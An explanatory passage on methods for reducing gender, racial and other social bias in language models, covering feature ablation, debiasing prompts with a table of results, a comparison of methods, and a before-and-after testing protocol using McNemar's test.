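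Removing features to reduce stereotyping can introduce a new error. When Shan and Mueller removed features chosen by attribution on a task that matched professions to education levels, gender and race stereotyping fell by about 10% each. But the education labels moved 75.5% further from US workforce statistics, because the model started to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Removing features chosen by correlation instead moved the labels about 31% closer to those statistics, but racial stereotyping rose by 3%.

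A test with ordinary sentences gave more encouraging results for gender. The model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, and 240 of the cases contradicted an occupational stereotype. Ablating the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these cases from 69.6% to 79.6%. However, the other ways of choosing features also gave gains of about 9 points, even though some of them had not reduced stereotyping in the word lists. Removing random features would show how much of the gain depends on which features are removed.

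### Prompts that ask for less bias

Prompting needs no access to a model's internals, but its effects vary. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four models which of two workers a pronoun referred to. They defined a model's bias for an occupation as the difference between how often it chose that occupation for "he" and for "she". Across 40 occupations, the biases in each model's next-word predictions correlated at 0.94 or more with those in its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

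In versions of Mistral and Falcon from before and after training to follow instructions, the biases correlated at 0.98 or more. The pattern in the base model therefore largely persisted through both further training and prompting. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average bias was 22.0 points in next-word predictions and 9.9 in prompted answers, even though the pattern across occupations was almost the same.

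The table shows how several debiasing prompts affect the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column gives the correlation with the biases in the model's next-word predictions.

| Prompt | Average bias | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 29.0 | 94.0% | 0.97 |
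| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7 | 90.3% | 0.69 |
| "Most" workers contradict the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% | −0.47 |
| "All" workers contradict the stereotype | 18.1 | 87.9% | −0.62 |

The last two prompts contained statements that reverse a stereotype, such as "all flutists are men". Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left the average bias at about 29 points, so the improvement came from the content of the reversed statements.

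The successes did not carry over reliably to other models or attributes. With neutral placeholders, the correlation remained at 0.88 in the larger Llama model, 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon. A prompt stating that all workers contradict the stereotype gave a correlation of −0.80 in the larger Llama model, which reversed much of the pattern instead of removing it. The same prompt left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues also found no prompt that worked consistently for other attributes, such as age and religion. They claim only that the base model's biases are correlated with the later ones, not that they cause them.

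### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what access the developer has, and then on what the model is for.

| Method | Access needed | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection or erasure | Vectors or activations | Classifiers that use a model's vectors | Indirect links survive, or useful information is lost |
| Feature ablation | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | One well-defined task | Opposite effects in another prompt format |
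| Prompting | None | Closed models and quick trials | Different effects in each model |
| Training | Weights or a fine-tuning service | A model with many uses | Changes in attributes outside the training data |

Prompting is a sensible first attempt because it is easy to try and to reverse. For a program that sorts CVs by their vectors, nonlinear erasure offers more protection than a single projection, and the developer can directly measure how much information about professions it removes. Feature ablation is useful for finding out what a model relies on, but it is risky in a general chatbot because its effects depend on the prompt. Training can teach a model when to use an attribute and when to ignore it, which projection can't do. The results on physical appearance suggest that the training data should cover several attributes, with both ambiguous and clear questions about each.

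Whichever method they choose, developers should run the same four tests before and after:

1. **The target attribute.** At least one test should use a different measure from the one that the method optimises. After projection, for example, a nonlinear classifier can check whether gender is still recoverable.
2. **Other attributes.** Each needs its own score, with ambiguous and clear questions kept separate.
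3. **Indirect cues.** The user's sport or hobby should change career advice less than before, and so should details that the user only mentions in passing, since models also respond to those. Legitimate uses of the cue should survive. A user who boxes should still get boxing gyms when asking where to train.
4. **General ability.** This includes coherence and accuracy, and also tasks in which the attribute matters, such as a medical question whose answer depends on the patient's sex.

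A control intervention of similar strength, such as intervening on a random direction or training on neutral data, should go through the same tests. If it has the same side effects, overlap between attributes probably did not cause them.

Comparing answers question by question makes the tests more sensitive. Paraschou and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the questions that changed from wrong to right (b) and from right to wrong (c) and calculates

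(b − c)² / (b + c)

If 30 answers improved and 60 got worse, the result is 900 / 90 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With nine attributes and two kinds of question, there are 18 such tests, and about one would pass that threshold by chance even if the method had no side effects. Developers should therefore use a stricter threshold or repeat any surprising result on new questions. They should also decide before the first test how large a loss they would accept.
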